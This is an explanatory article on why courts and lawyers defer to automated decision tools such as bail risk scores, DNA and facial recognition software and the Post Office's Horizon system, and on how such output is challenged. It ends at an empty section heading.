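# Why courts and lawyers defer to automated decision tools, and how such tools are challenged

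## What does it mean for a court or a lawyer to defer to an automated tool?

Courts now decide many cases partly on the output of computer programs. A judge setting bail may see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to return for trial. A jury may hear that a DNA program linked the accused to a weapon, and a tribunal may have to rule on a debt that a welfare agency's software calculated. The term *automated decision tool* covers any software whose output serves as evidence, advice or the decision itself in a legal matter, whether or not the software uses machine learning (methods by which a program derives its own rules from data).

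A court or lawyer defers to an automated tool by accepting its output without checking whether it is right in the case at hand. The usual worry is automation bias, a tendency to follow a machine's advice and stop looking for information that contradicts it. How often this happens in court is disputed, and it varies a good deal with the kind of tool and the person using it.

### Four kinds of tool

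Risk assessment instruments estimate the chance that a person will miss court or be arrested again. One widely used in the United States is the Public Safety Assessment, which judges see at bail hearings in several states. Its nine factors all come from the defendant's age, current charge and record, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper. For example, a 21-year-old man arrested for shoplifting might have another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence) and one court date missed last year. Under the points system in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), he gets one point towards "failure to appear" for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date. Those four points convert to a score of 4 on a scale that runs to 6. Towards "new criminal arrest" he gets two points for being under 23,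 three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date. Those seven points convert to a score of 5. If he were 23 and everything else were the same, he would score 4. A locally written table then matches the scores to conditions of release.

A risk score doesn't require artificial intelligence, and the Public Safety Assessment is typical in not using it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, concludes that most instruments now in use appear to rest on older statistical methods. The only exception it identifies is a machine-learning system at Pennsylvania's parole board. When judges are said to defer to "AI" at a bail hearing, they are usually deferring to a weighted checklist that a defence lawyer could recompute by hand.

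The results of forensic software are harder to reproduce by hand. This software interprets physical or digital traces for use in criminal cases. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) describes two common types, both of which require people to make choices before the program produces a result. With facial recognition, a police officer picks a photograph of an unknown person, sometimes edits it, and runs it against a database of known faces. The program returns a list of candidates, and the officer compares them with the photograph by eye. With DNA mixture software, a laboratory analyst enters the profile from the crime scene and the suspect's profile, then tells the program how many people probably contributed to the mixture and which two hypotheses to compare. The program returns a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA evidence is a thousand times more probable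 if the suspect contributed than if unknown people account for all of it. It does not mean that the odds are a thousand to one that the suspect contributed, since those odds also depend on the rest of the evidence.

Business and accounting systems are built to run companies, but prosecutors and claimants sometimes use their records as evidence. The notorious example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, whose false figures helped to convict hundreds of people who ran local branches. The UK government's consultation paper *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) proposes to separate evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from material that a device merely captures, such as text messages or photographs. This distinction is useful but not always clear. For example, the paper treats breathalyser readouts as captured material,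 although a breathalyser also calculates its reading.

Finally, benefit calculators apply the rules of a welfare scheme to a claimant's details. A program might use a woman's wages, rent and number of children to calculate her monthly payment, or to issue a demand for repayment if the agency has paid her too much. It makes no forecast and usually uses no statistics. It can go wrong because its record of her wages is wrong or because whoever wrote it misread the law.

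### Where deference can happen

Software output can escape examination at four different points in a legal matter, and different people are responsible at each.

The first question is admissibility, meaning whether the court will hear the evidence at all. A prosecutor decides to offer the result, a defence lawyer decides whether to object, and the judge rules. *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence that American federal judges use, describes the judge at this stage as a gatekeeper. But this role depends on the lawyers, because the judge may have little reason to examine the evidence if the defence doesn't object.

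In a jury trial, the jurors decide how much admitted evidence counts, which lawyers call its weight. In other trials, a judge or magistrate decides. Jurors may give an admitted DNA result little or no weight. A juror defers if she takes the judge's decision to admit the result as a sign that someone has already checked it.

In bail, sentencing and parole, a tool's output usually serves as advice. The law gives the judge or board discretion, meaning a choice within limits, and the score is one of several factors to consider. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, states in *How the PSA Works* that the tool "does not replace judicial discretion". Whether that is true in practice depends on how judges behave, which a tool's publisher can't settle.

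The fourth point is review, when a person affected by an agency's use of a calculation appeals, and a tribunal member or judge must decide whether the agency got it right. Deference can happen twice here, because the official trusted the software and the tribunal trusts the official. A tribunal member may not even learn that a program produced the figure.

Lawyers also defer outside the courtroom, out of public view. Jin and Salehi note that many American police departments treat a facial recognition match as a lead that is not enough by itself for an arrest. A detective or prosecutor who forgets this can build a case around the match. A defence lawyer who advises a client to plead guilty because of a DNA report has also deferred, and the plea means no jury will weigh the report.

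Rules about the burden of proof, which determine which side must prove a point, can increase or reduce deference to a tool. In a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove guilt. But English law also has a rebuttable presumption that a computer was working correctly. The court accepts this until the other side produces some evidence against it, and only then must the party relying on the computer prove that it worked. A defendant who can't see inside the system may find it very hard to produce that evidence. Even a perfectly sceptical judge would have to apply the rule, so this sort of deference has little to do with psychology.

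### When is it reasonable to rely on a tool?

People constantly rely on instruments they haven't checked themselves, and courts could hardly function otherwise. Accepting a tool's output is therefore not wrong in itself, but it is hard to tell sensible reliance from misplaced reliance.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it. The paper adopts a definition that is standard in research on people working with AI advice, under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

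Judging reliance on a tool by its outcome works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answers. It suits a bail hearing less well, because nobody in the room knows whether the defendant will turn up in three months. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a better fit, which is to judge the strategy behind the reliance. By that standard, following a tool can be appropriate even when it turns out to be wrong, provided that its past performance gave good reason to expect it to do better than the person would have done alone. The paper also points out that some outputs are easy to verify and others aren't. If a program claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace it. A prediction of reoffending can't be checked this way, even if the tool lists the factors behind it.

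Automated tools differ quite sharply in how far courts and lawyers can check their results. A tribunal can recalculate a benefit payment from the wage slips and the statute. An accountant can compare a branch's books with its bank records, if the defence can get both. A lawyer can check a risk score's arithmetic and inputs, such as whether a listed conviction really belongs to the defendant, but not the forecast. Much of the justification for relying on a forecast, or on a likelihood ratio from a complicated DNA mixture, has to come from the tool's track record.

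Validation establishes that record by testing the tool on cases with known answers and counting how often it is wrong. Its errors can be false positives or false negatives. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released, and a tool flags 200 of the 1,000 as high risk, including 60 of those 100. The other 140 people flagged are false positives, because they would have appeared. The 40 people who would miss court but were not flagged are false negatives. The false positive rate is 140 out of the 900 who would have appeared, or about 16%, and the false negative rate is 40 out of the 100 who would miss court, or 40%.

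A vendor could truthfully describe this tool as 82% accurate, but a tool that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate, because most people turn up. Of the people this tool flagged, 70% would have come to court. This is why Baker and Hobart want judges to ask for the false positive and false negative rates separately. These rates also depend on where someone sets the threshold for "high risk". With a lower threshold, the tool misses fewer people who would fail to appear but flags more who would have appeared. Data cannot settle which error is worse, so whoever set the threshold made a value judgement before the score reached the courtroom.

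Validation also has gaps. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check whether the software gets the answer right, but nobody can run an equivalent test for bail, because people held in jail have no chance to miss court or be rearrested on release. Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence Over Imitation*, warn that developers build pretrial tools only on the outcomes of released defendants, who were probably lower risk than those detained. They cite a 2009 survey in which only 41% of jurisdictions were using an instrument validated in the previous five years. The figure is old, but it shows how easily a court can adopt a tool and never go back to test it. Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues also know of no attempt to check whether pretrial staff score these instruments accurately and consistently.

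A tool's good record on one task isn't enough reason to defer to it on another. Baker and Hobart tell judges to ask what a tool was designed and tested for, and whether the court is using it for that purpose. For example, a score validated for predicting missed court dates doesn't support a longer prison sentence.

So a judge is justified in relying on a score if she knows that researchers tested the instrument on local defendants and roughly how often it errs, even though she can't verify the forecast. A judge who gives the same score the same weight without knowing whether anyone ever tested the instrument is deferring in the sense that matters here, even if the score happens to be right.

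### Agreement is not influence

Suppose researchers find that judges who see a risk score follow its recommendation in 70 cases out of 100. That sounds like a lot of deference. But judges and checklists look at much the same things, so judges who never see the score will often reach the same result anyway. Say they would match it in 65 cases out of 100. Then showing the score has produced a net change of 5 cases, not 70. The 70% is the agreement rate; the 5 points are the tool's influence. (Net, because the score might have pulled eight decisions towards its recommendation and pushed three away.)

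Real figures from Dane County, Wisconsin, closely resemble the invented ones. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment there in which chance determined whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. In the 943 hearings without it, the judge's decision matched the unseen recommendation 69.9% of the time. In the 948 hearings with it, the figure was 75.5%, a difference of 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The share of cases given cash bail barely changed, at 25.2% without the assessment and 25.6% with it, so the score seems to have changed which defendants got cash bail more than how many did.

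A judge's decisions can match a checklist she has never seen, because she may already rely on similar factors. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, and tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. After they set aside the cases that no good tree could explain, at least 85% of decisions followed such a tree for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Age, earlier warrants and the type of crime mattered for most of the magistrates, and the Public Safety Assessment also draws on age, record and charge. The result is a little less striking because the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so a tree that always refused would have done nearly as well overall. Agreement can therefore also be high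 because the judge and the tool both usually oppose release.

The same difficulty arises with a single decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when a person's first view already matches the advice. A judge who orders cash bail for a man with a score of 6 may have deferred to the score completely or never looked at it. Researchers can only tell which by withholding the score in some cases, as in Dane County, or by recording the judge's intended decision before she sees it. Even then, if the score has little influence, judges may have ignored it rather than considered and rejected it.

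## Why might people in court accept a tool's output without checking it?

A judge who follows a risk score may trust it too much, have only a few minutes for the hearing, or want protection from blame if the defendant she releases commits a crime. A defence lawyer who doesn't challenge a DNA result may have no money for an expert. These reasons look the same to someone watching in court, but they call for different remedies (a training course won't help the lawyer with no money), and each should leave different evidence.

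### Automation bias

The best-known explanation is automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems. In their account, people grow complacent about a system when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with it for their attention, so a heavy workload does more harm than awe of computers.

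Accepting a good tool's advice usually improves results, so a high rate of acceptance doesn't reveal automation bias. In *Automation bias*, a research review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted that most studies find better overall performance with decision-support software, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. The sign of the bias is therefore a mistake that someone makes with the tool and would have avoided without it.

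The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. These gaps are large, but they overstate how far bad advice pulled the radiologists below their unaided accuracy, because the higher figures include any help from correct suggestions.

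A radiologist can look at the image again, but a judge can recheck only a score's inputs, not its forecast. Studies of automation bias in court should therefore look for input errors that judges could have caught but didn't. For example, a score might count someone else's conviction even though the correct record is in the same file. If judges miss such errors more often when a program has added up the points than when a clerk has, automation bias is a good explanation, but if they miss them equally often, they may just not be reading the file.

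### Do people prefer advice from a machine?

People might also think more highly of advice because they believe a computer produced it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested this by giving people identical advice under different labels. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. They then measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance available:

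weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who estimates 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and moves to 153 has a weight on advice of 0.5, because they moved halfway. The average was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labeled as a person's. Participants also gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and guessed how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected participants to give more weight to advice labeled as a person's.

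Even so, participants moved less than halfway towards the algorithm's figure. A juror who behaved like this would adjust her view of the case without fully adopting the algorithm's. Taking advice from an algorithm is also different from letting it decide. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people see machine adjudication as less fair than human judging.

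None of the six experiments included legal professionals. The nearest equivalent was 70 people who worked in American national security. They gave little weight to advice from either source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 online workers. Logg and colleagues connect this to an experiment by Jacobson and colleagues (2011), in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts. If professional experience generally has this effect, software should sway jurors more than judges.

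Watching a tool make mistakes can make people less willing to use it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of students and online workers, again without any lawyers. In one task, participants forecast how well business students had done, then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Some had already watched the model make 15 forecasts and seen the right answer after each. They were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although it beat the humans in all five studies. Across the studies, 741 participants saw both the model and a human make forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. This group was still among the least likely to choose it.

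Participants judged their own errors much less harshly than the model's. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged about 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts, and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in their own forecasts.

The two sets of experiments are more compatible than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was, and Dietvorst and colleagues found no general dislike of the model among people who hadn't yet seen it err. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, and to lose faith in it when they see it fail.

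Much then depends on whether people in court see a tool's failures. Jurors hear only one DNA result, so they have little chance to learn of errors. Bail judges may learn that a defendant with a low score missed court, but they never learn whether a high-scoring defendant they jailed would have turned up. If seeing errors reduces trust in court as it does in the laboratory, judges should gradually lose confidence in low scores but not in high ones.

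### How reliance changes with use

Most experiments can't detect whether people respond differently to a tool as they keep using it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. Over time, users might accept the advice more readily, start to ignore it (known in hospitals as alert fatigue), or slowly learn when to trust it.

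Wang and Baiocchi separate several effects that a single average would combine. Suppose a judge gets 70 of every 100 decisions right unaided, 76 when she first sees a tool, and 72 after a year with it. The immediate effect is a gain of 6, the habituation effect is a loss of 4, and the overall gain is 2. If the court then withdraws the tool and she gets only 66 right, the skilling effect is a loss of 4, because she now decides less accurately alone than if she had never used it.

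In the Dane County experiment, the same judge saw the score in some hearings and not in others, so the judge was getting used to the tool even while deciding cases without the score. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who becomes more responsive to a tool as she sees its advice in a larger share of her cases. If real judges behave that way, an experiment that shows the score in half of all hearings will understate its influence in a court that always shows it. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues tested the Dane County data for such spillovers and found none, but that Imai and colleagues acknowledged their test may have been too weak to detect them.

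There is little long-run evidence from real courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) of sentencing in Virginia, where a tool's recommendations became less influential over time. That decline is consistent with aversion or alert fatigue rather than growing automation bias, which would have made the recommendations more influential.

### The pull of a number

A tool's output may influence people partly just because it includes a number. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just considered, even an arbitrary one, an effect called anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The effect was smaller or absent when the number was incidental.

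There is direct evidence about anchoring in courts. Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled the legal studies and concluded that salient numbers can shift damages awards and prison terms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi include anchoring among the biases that experiments have found in both professional judges and jurors.

It is less clear how far anchoring applies to software. A prosecutor's request for eight years is a possible sentence, but a score of 5 out of 6 for failure to appear isn't an amount of bail or a number of months, so it gives the judge no obvious figure to start from. Anchoring seems more plausible for a welfare debt. A tribunal that found a mistake in an agency's calculation might reduce the total when it should recalculate the debt from the wage slips, and its final figure would then be too close to the agency's.

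An anchor should also influence people regardless of who or what supplies it. In the weight-guessing experiment, people moved 0.30 of the way towards advice labelled as human, two-thirds as far as they moved towards advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. Some of that movement was surely sensible use of advice. Still, before attributing a judge's move towards a number to software, researchers would need to test how she responds to the same number from a probation officer.

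### Caseloads and blame

Judges took shortcuts long before they had risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ebbesen and Konecni (1975) of judges who claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a rule that used only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. A judge with many cases to hear may therefore defer to a score just as she once deferred to the prosecutor, and check it no more closely.

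If caseload is the cause, the same judge should follow the score more often on a day with forty hearings than on a day with ten, and she should also follow prosecutors and pretrial officers more often. If she followed only the software more often, that would suggest automation bias instead.

A tool's output can also protect a judge from blame. If a man commits a serious crime after she releases him, she can answer that the assessment recommended release. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright finds that the recommendation about what to do has an effect separate from that of the tool's risk prediction. The results are consistent with judges expecting less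 blame for mistakes when they can point to a recommendation. They don't prove it, since judges might also follow a recommendation because they take it as their court's policy.

Unlike automation bias, fear of blame can make a judge follow a tool she distrusts. Its effect should also depend on whether others can see the recommendation. If a court gave judges the recommendation privately and kept it off the record, they would have the same information but much less protection from blame, so the recommendation should influence them less. Interviews with judges, such as those by the sociologist Sino Esthappan, are another way to explore this motive, though few people readily admit to acting out of fear of blame.

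### When a challenge isn't worth the cost

Lawyers can also have good reason not to challenge a tool's output. Suppose a DNA program is wrong in 5% of cases, and the lawyers for 1,000 defendants must each decide whether to contest its result. When the result is wrong, a challenge exposes the error one time in five. No lawyer knows whether her client is among the 50 or so with a wrong result, so her chance of success is 5% of 20%, or 1%. If an expert costs $5,000, she spends the money on finding a witness instead. The other 999 lawyers make similar choices, so about 50 wrong results stand and the court record doesn't show that any of them were wrong.

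Every lawyer in this example could be quite sure that the program sometimes fails and still make a defensible choice for her own client by not challenging its result. If all 1,000 challenged the result, they would spend $5 million to expose about ten errors, or $500,000 per error. One of those errors might reveal a fault that affects hundreds of other defendants, but the lawyer who pays for the expert has only one client to help. The company that sells the program has a stake in all 1,000 cases and can spend accordingly.

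Lawyers are selective about which results they challenge. If a client has a solid alibi, the chance that the program is wrong might be 50%, and a challenge would then succeed one time in ten. So challenges should be more common where other evidence already casts doubt on the result, and errors should go unnoticed where the software is the main evidence and the defendant has little evidence to contradict it.

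Cost is one of the easier explanations to test, because someone else can pay for an expert. A law school clinic could offer experts for free. If challenges then became common, cost had been the obstacle, but if lawyers turned the offer down, they probably trusted the tool's output. Public defenders have also discussed obstacles like cost in interviews with researchers.

### Presumptions and precedent

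Legal rules can also produce deference. English law, for example, explicitly presumes that computers work correctly. If this presumption causes the deference, changing it should change outcomes, even with the same judges and software.

Precedent has a less visible effect. Later courts may treat a record without exposed errors as a sign of reliability, but how much it proves depends on how many people looked for errors. A program that is wrong in 5% of cases and one that is wrong in 0.1% will both have clean records if nobody challenges them, so the records give no reason to prefer either. If 20 lawyers with randomly chosen cases challenge each program, and a challenge exposes an existing error one time in five, the worse program still has an 82% chance of keeping a clean record, against 99.6% for the better one. A clean record is then only 1.2 times as likely for the better program, which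 is very weak evidence. If 1,000 lawyers challenge each program, the worse one's chance falls to about one in 23,000, so a clean record is strong evidence that a program is the better one.

Repeated citation can make a program seem more thoroughly examined than it was. Suppose the first judge to admit the program hears only from the company's expert, because the defence can't afford one. The second judge cites the first, the third cites both, and the tenth can cite nine rulings in the program's favour, though there has been only one hearing on the science, and it was one-sided. Even if those rulings don't bind the tenth judge, to exclude the program she would have to explain why nine colleagues were wrong. This lowers the next defence lawyer's chance of success, which was already only 1%.

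Relying on earlier rulings is sensible when the first hearing was thorough, and courts would waste a lot of time if they re-examined every familiar method. Lawyers can judge how thorough the earlier scrutiny was by following the citations back and counting the hearings at which a defence expert had tested the program or examined how it works. They can also check which version of the program those hearings considered, and for what task, since a ruling on a simple two-person DNA mixture provides little support for a result from a five-person mixture.

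## Why did English courts presume that the Post Office's computer was right?

Until 2000, a prosecutor in an English court who wanted to rely on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have presumed that it was, unless the defence produces some evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches both before and after the change, so its cases offer some evidence of how far a legal rule can make courts defer to computers. That evidence is hard to interpret because the Post Office also withheld what it knew about faults in its software.

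### Section 69 and its repeal

Under the older rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could accept a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if the party relying on it met two conditions, according to the UK government's consultation paper. The party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault could not have affected the document.

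Section 69 was easier to satisfy than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords held that a witness did not have to be a computer expert to satisfy it, and accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working.

In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69 and put nothing in its place. Prosecutors were using more and more computer records, and the systems were becoming too complicated for one witness to vouch for. A business that received a printout from another company's computer could hardly prove how that computer had been running. The Commission also thought that section 69 missed the main causes of error, because most computer errors were obvious or came from someone entering the wrong data. Mason, a barrister who edits a standard work on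 electronic evidence, recounts in the magazine *Counsel* that the Commission concluded the section served "no useful purpose". The Crown Prosecution Service and the Post Office both wanted the repeal.

Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, with effect from 2000. The repeal left in place an old common-law presumption that "mechanical instruments" were in working order at the relevant time. The Commission understood this presumption to cover computers.

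The Commission recognised that a defendant who did not know how the machine worked might struggle to produce evidence of a fault. It said that very little evidence might be enough if she could not be expected to find more, and it trusted courts not to convict people merely because they had failed to produce evidence they had no means of getting.

On this view, a defendant has only the evidential burden of raising a doubt about the computer, not the legal burden of proving that it was wrong. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the distinction is crucial. Suppose a defendant tells the court that £2,000 vanished from her accounts overnight while the branch was shut, and that the same happened to a colleague. If that is enough to raise a doubt, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was sound. If the judge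 expects her to identify the fault in the code, she cannot do so, because she has never seen the code.

Critics think the Commission went wrong much earlier, when it chose its comparison. Mason says it reasoned from breath-testing devices. A technician can check a breathalyser against a sample of known strength, but a national accounting system has no such quick check. James Christie, a software testing consultant, compared the Commission's report with the works it cited. In a passage Mason quotes, Christie concludes that the Commission had "misunderstood, or misrepresented" its main sources in favour of repeal, and that the experts it cited had all wanted courts to focus on whether computer evidence was reliable.

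Mason also objects that the presumption doesn't account for the difference between hardware and software. A machine with broken hardware stops doing what its makers built it to do, but one with a software mistake can carry out its instructions perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Such a computer is "operating properly" in one sense, which would also be a problem for section 69, since it used the same words.

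A presumption of reliability can mislead even when a system is nearly always right. If software produced monthly accounts for 12,000 branches and got 99.99% of them right, about 14 of the 144,000 accounts each year would be wrong. If all 14 showed money missing, and theft accounted for another 50 shortfalls, more than one in five of the shortfalls that reached an investigator would be false. The system's overall record would be excellent, but courts see the accounts where money seems to be missing, rather than a random sample.

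### How a shortfall became a theft

The Post Office began installing Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, across its network in 1999. Most of its users were subpostmasters, who ran local branches as independent businesses under contract. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure.

Suppose a branch starts the week with £10,000 in cash, takes in £30,000 and pays out £25,000. The safe should hold £15,000, and it does. But a fault has made Horizon record a £2,000 deposit twice, so its balance is £17,000. The screen shows a £2,000 shortfall and no sign of a fault.

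The Post Office told subpostmasters that they had to cover such losses, and many used their savings. Others declared that they had the amount Horizon expected, often because they could not otherwise start the next accounting period and open the branch. In this example, the subpostmaster would declare £17,000. The accounts would then contain both the software's error and her false declaration, and only the declaration could be a crime.

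When auditors counted the cash, they found the shortfall and the false declaration. Prosecutors could present the declaration as a thief's attempt to hide what she had taken. But it was weak evidence of theft, because an honest person who couldn't explain the shortfall or afford to repay it had much the same reason to make a false declaration.

A theft charge might rest on little besides the computer's figures, as it did for Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. The Post Office's own investigator reported that he had found no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her anyway, then dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

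### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, where auditors found about £74,000 missing in January 2008. She admitted false accounting but denied theft. Her trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010 was one of the few in which the defence directly challenged Horizon's reliability before a jury.

The defence's expert, Charles McLachlan, could describe ways in which a system like Horizon might create a false shortfall, but he needed records from the Post Office and Fujitsu to show that one of them had happened in West Byfleet. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for disclosure and argued that she could not have a fair trial without it, but the court let the case go ahead. The main expert evidence in favour of Horizon came from Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, which supplied the system.

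The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that she was eight weeks pregnant and was sentenced on her son's tenth birthday (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Around the time of the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault that had produced wrong figures at about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that news of it could affect court cases, but the defence never received those notes. After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer emailed colleagues that he hoped it would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon. One conviction could help produce others, because a lawyer advising the next subpostmaster would have learned that a defence with its own expert had challenged Horizon and lost, but not what evidence that defence had lacked.

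In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known about faults he failed to mention in his evidence to courts. Misra's lawyers did not see this advice until 2020.

### How the convictions fell

No single defendant got a full examination of Horizon, but about 550 subpostmasters did by suing the Post Office together. Their experts could study Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, and the trial on Horizon alone took months. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of the system was "not remotely robust". Faults in the software could create apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, and Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data from a distance. Misra's defence had raised the possibility of faults nine years earlier, but the claimants in *Bates* had the documents and the money to prove them.

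In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, including those of Hamilton and Misra. In those 39 cases, Horizon's data had been essential to the prosecution, and the Post Office had failed to investigate the system's reliability or disclose what it knew. The court held that the defendants could not have had fair trials and that prosecuting them at all had been an affront to justice. It observed that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to show that no loss had occurred.

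Appeals were slow, and many of those convicted never brought one. Parliament therefore quashed the remaining convictions itself, through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. The Act covers alleged offences from September 1996, when trials of Horizon began, to the end of 2018, but excludes cases that the Court of Appeal had already considered. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords in February 2026 that a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998 had received a letter the previous Saturday telling her that her conviction had been overturned.

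A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that senior people at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon system could produce false figures, yet the Post Office continued to say that the system's data was always accurate. The inquiry also heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

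The 2024 Act does not cover convictions based on Capture, an earlier accounting program that the Post Office supplied to branches on floppy disks. Unlike Horizon, it did not connect branches to a network. Lord Beamish put the number of these cases at fewer than 30. In the Lords debate of 10 March 2026, he said that the first was on its way to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was continuing the case. By then the government, which owns the Post Office, had agreed to compensate Capture's victims.

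### Who deferred to Horizon?

The Post Office's lawyers had the best chance to check the system and the clearest duty to do so. The Post Office was the supposed victim of the thefts, but it also investigated them, prosecuted them and controlled access to the data. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage of the *Hamilton* judgment in which the Post Office accepted that it had a duty to make sure the evidence was accurate where a prosecution depended on Horizon's data. It also accepted that it should have followed up reasonable lines of enquiry that subpostmasters raised, because they had so little ability to investigate for themselves. Some of its staff may have sincerely believed that Horizon was reliable, but that better explains a failure to look for faults than silence about faults they already knew of.

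Defence lawyers were in a much weaker position. A solicitor might have a client who had admitted signing false accounts and faced prison on a theft charge, which the prosecution would drop if she pleaded guilty to false accounting. The solicitor had no evidence of a fault in Horizon and no budget to look for one. A solicitor could advise a guilty plea without trusting the software, but this was still deference, because nobody then examined Horizon's figure.

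Judges could order the Post Office to hand over documents, so they had more power than defence lawyers to find out what was wrong. Mason complains that judges frequently confuse the presumption with the separate rules on disclosure, and refuse requests for further documents on procedural grounds or because of the supposed cost. This is circular, because a defendant needs documents to cast doubt on the computer, and the judge wants to see some doubt before ordering them. Some judges may also have found the defence implausible. Lord Beamish described the case of June Tooby, a County Durham postmistress who represented herself and told a judge why she thought Capture was wrong. By his account, the judge dismissed the idea out of hand.

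The cases give fairly little support to the idea that jurors were overawed by a computer. Some juries acquitted subpostmasters, including Nichola Arch and Suzanne Palmer, so jurors evidently didn't treat Horizon's records as conclusive. The jury in Misra's trial heard an expert on each side, one of whom had inside knowledge of the system, and believing him was not obviously unreasonable. Jurors could weigh only the evidence the lawyers presented, so even sceptical ones could not have known about a fault that nobody had mentioned.

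### How much did the presumption cause?

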